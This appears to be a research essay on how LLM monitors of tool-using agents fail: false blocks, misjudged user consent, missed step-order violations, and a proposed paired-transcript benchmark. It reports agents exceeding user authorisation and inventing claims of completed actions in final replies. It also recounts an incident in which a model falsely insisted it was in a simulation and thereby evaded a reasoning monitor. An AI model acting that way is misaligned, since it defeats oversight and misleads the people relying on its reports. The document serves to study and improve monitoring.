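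After the guard in *AgentPolicyForge* flags a call, the same model reviews the suspected violation and can reject it, for example because the rule doesn't apply to that agent or because the evidence satisfies the rule. This partial remedy should remove many careless errors, but a model that got the order of events wrong may still confirm the violation.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. After a false block, the agent usually retries once, looking for another way to do the task. Low precision is therefore acceptable in an overseer that blocks actions before they happen, as long as the total number of blocks stays small. It is a much bigger problem when every flag goes to a person who has to read a long transcript.

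Nobody seems to have published how often real agent runs break a rule about order, and the share may be very small. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow written procedures, reports that agents rarely made the right calls in the wrong order. Missing calls accounted for 76% of the failures. Typically, an agent changed something without first looking up the information the procedure required. To catch that, an overseer has to notice that the lookup is missing, but it doesn't have to work out the order of events.

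When order violations are rare, a smaller share of an overseer's flags are correct. With one violation in 10,000 transcripts and a 2% error rate, about one flag in 200 would be correct. But an overseer that tracks order poorly would also miss few violations, so developers might do better to concentrate on skipped steps. However, *MANTRA* tests tool calls on prepared tasks, and its results may not hold for cases such as a late approval from a user or an edit made after the tests were run.

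The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the problem depends on how often order violations happen and how often current overseers reverse the order of the events that determine whether a violation occurred. Nobody has measured either rate well.

### The case that judgement is the weak point

Developers who examine their overseers' mistakes mostly find errors of judgement. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that as approval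 for the new one.

An overseer could make these mistakes even if it got the order of every step right, because they concern what an approval covered rather than when it was given.

Mohammadi's results point the same way. One type of fault in that test was an invented promise in the agent's final reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription when the record shows no cancellation. A 14-billion-parameter model, told to check every step, missed 41 of these 50 faults. In 39 of the 41 it discussed the reply, and in 11 it cited the invented sentence and accepted it. The model had clearly found the relevant text in those 11 cases, so neither a failure to search nor an order error explains those misses.

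An overseer can also believe an agent's false account of events. In one of the security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, although there was plenty of evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic later gave the transcripts of the three main incidents to a new set of monitors that read the agent's reasoning. The monitors caught two but missed this one, because the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor that no real system was at risk.

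Part of the problem may be how the overseer expresses what it has worked out, or what people ask it to do. Small models' internal activity indicated the faulty step in a failed run better than their answers did, though that finding has several possible explanations. Mohammadi compared two versions of the same overseer, both of which saw every step, on faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged. When told to check each step, the overseer flagged all of the faults and none of the matching clean runs. When told to judge only the reply, its flag rate was just 69 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the clean ones.

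This is the most direct evidence about why overseers go wrong, and it suggests that judgement errors are currently the bigger problem. But it can't show that order errors are rare, because none of these tests was built around events whose order decides the verdict, and 52 actions are too few to reveal an error that happens 2% of the time. At that rate, order errors could still cause most of the false alarms in a large collection of well-behaved runs, even if judgement errors caused most of the misses.

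### A test with matched transcripts

A direct test would use pairs of transcripts that are identical, including the agent's final report, except for the order of two events. In one version, the user approves a deletion just before it happens, and in the other, just after. The overseer should clear the first version and flag the second.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a language model overseeing an agent notices steps done in the wrong order. Mohammadi's test comes closest. A script correctly handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. A program then makes one change to a correct run and replays the later steps so that the results still fit. Each faulty run is therefore paired with the correct run it came from. One of the six kinds of fault is a refund without the required eligibility check, and the 14-billion-parameter model caught all of these when told to check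 each step. But an overseer can catch this fault by noticing that the check is missing. If the check had come after the refund, both events would be in the record, and the overseer would have to notice their order.

Other tests have the same gap. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to damage an agent's transcript, such as changing a tool's result or removing a step, but none of them reorders the steps. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), which is about training agents to use tools, includes a rule that swaps neighbouring steps while keeping each piece of code together with its output, but it doesn't measure how well an overseer detects a swap.

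*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) measured detection of order errors, but with an automaton, a simple program that learns which kinds of step can follow each other. It rejected 90 to 100% of transcripts in which two neighbouring steps had been swapped. Many of these swaps produce a sequence that could never occur, such as an agent calling a tool when it should be waiting for the user's reply. A test for overseers should use only swaps that leave a believable transcript, because otherwise a model could detect the swap without understanding why the order mattered.

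The pairs make it possible to separate real detection from a general tendency to flag things. In Mohammadi's test, an 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of the faults, which sounds impressive until one learns that it flagged every clean run too. The more useful score is the difference between the two rates:

Δ = share of faulty versions flagged − share of clean versions flagged

Δ is the fraction of faulty versions an overseer flags minus the fraction of clean versions it flags. An overseer that ignores order has a Δ of 0. An overseer that reverses the two events with probability e but otherwise judges perfectly flags 1 − e of the faulty versions and e of the clean ones, so Δ = 1 − 2e. With a 2% error rate, Δ is 0.96.

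The test also needs pairs in which the order of the swapped events makes no difference, because reordering alone can change a model's verdict. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) had six models decide whether to allow 98 proposed actions, and showed them the same evidence in different orders. Depending on the model, the decision changed in 7 to 47% of comparisons between two random orders, but in at most 2.8% of comparisons between identical presentations. If an overseer's verdict changes as often when the order doesn't matter as when it does, the overseer is reacting to the presentation and not to what the agent did.

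To tell order errors from judgement errors, the tester should also ask, in a separate session, which of the two events came first.

| Answer about the order | Verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The overseer understood the case |
| Right | Wrong | It misjudged the case, or never compared the two events until asked |
| Wrong | Wrong | Order error |
| Wrong | Right | Luck, or some clue other than the order |

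The second row would be the most informative. If most wrong verdicts fell there, better step labels would help little, and developers would have to improve the overseer's instructions or judgement. If most fell in the third row, a program that compares step numbers could correct many of them.

A tester could then change one condition at a time: the length of the transcript, the distance between the two events, the number of similar approvals nearby, or whether the steps are numbered. If they are numbered, the swapped entries should be renumbered so that both versions count upwards without gaps. Otherwise, the overseer could detect the swap from the numbering alone.

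Finding enough transcripts shouldn't be hard. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers the rule that an irreversible action needs prior approval for the same object, and it uses public collections of recorded runs. One collection, from the security benchmark AgentDojo, has about 36,700 runs. Many recorded runs will contain no approvals, so a researcher would have to add them and check that the later steps still make sense. A few hundred pairs would reveal a large problem with order. Showing that an overseer is reliable enough to search for one violation among a thousand runs would take several thousand pairs.
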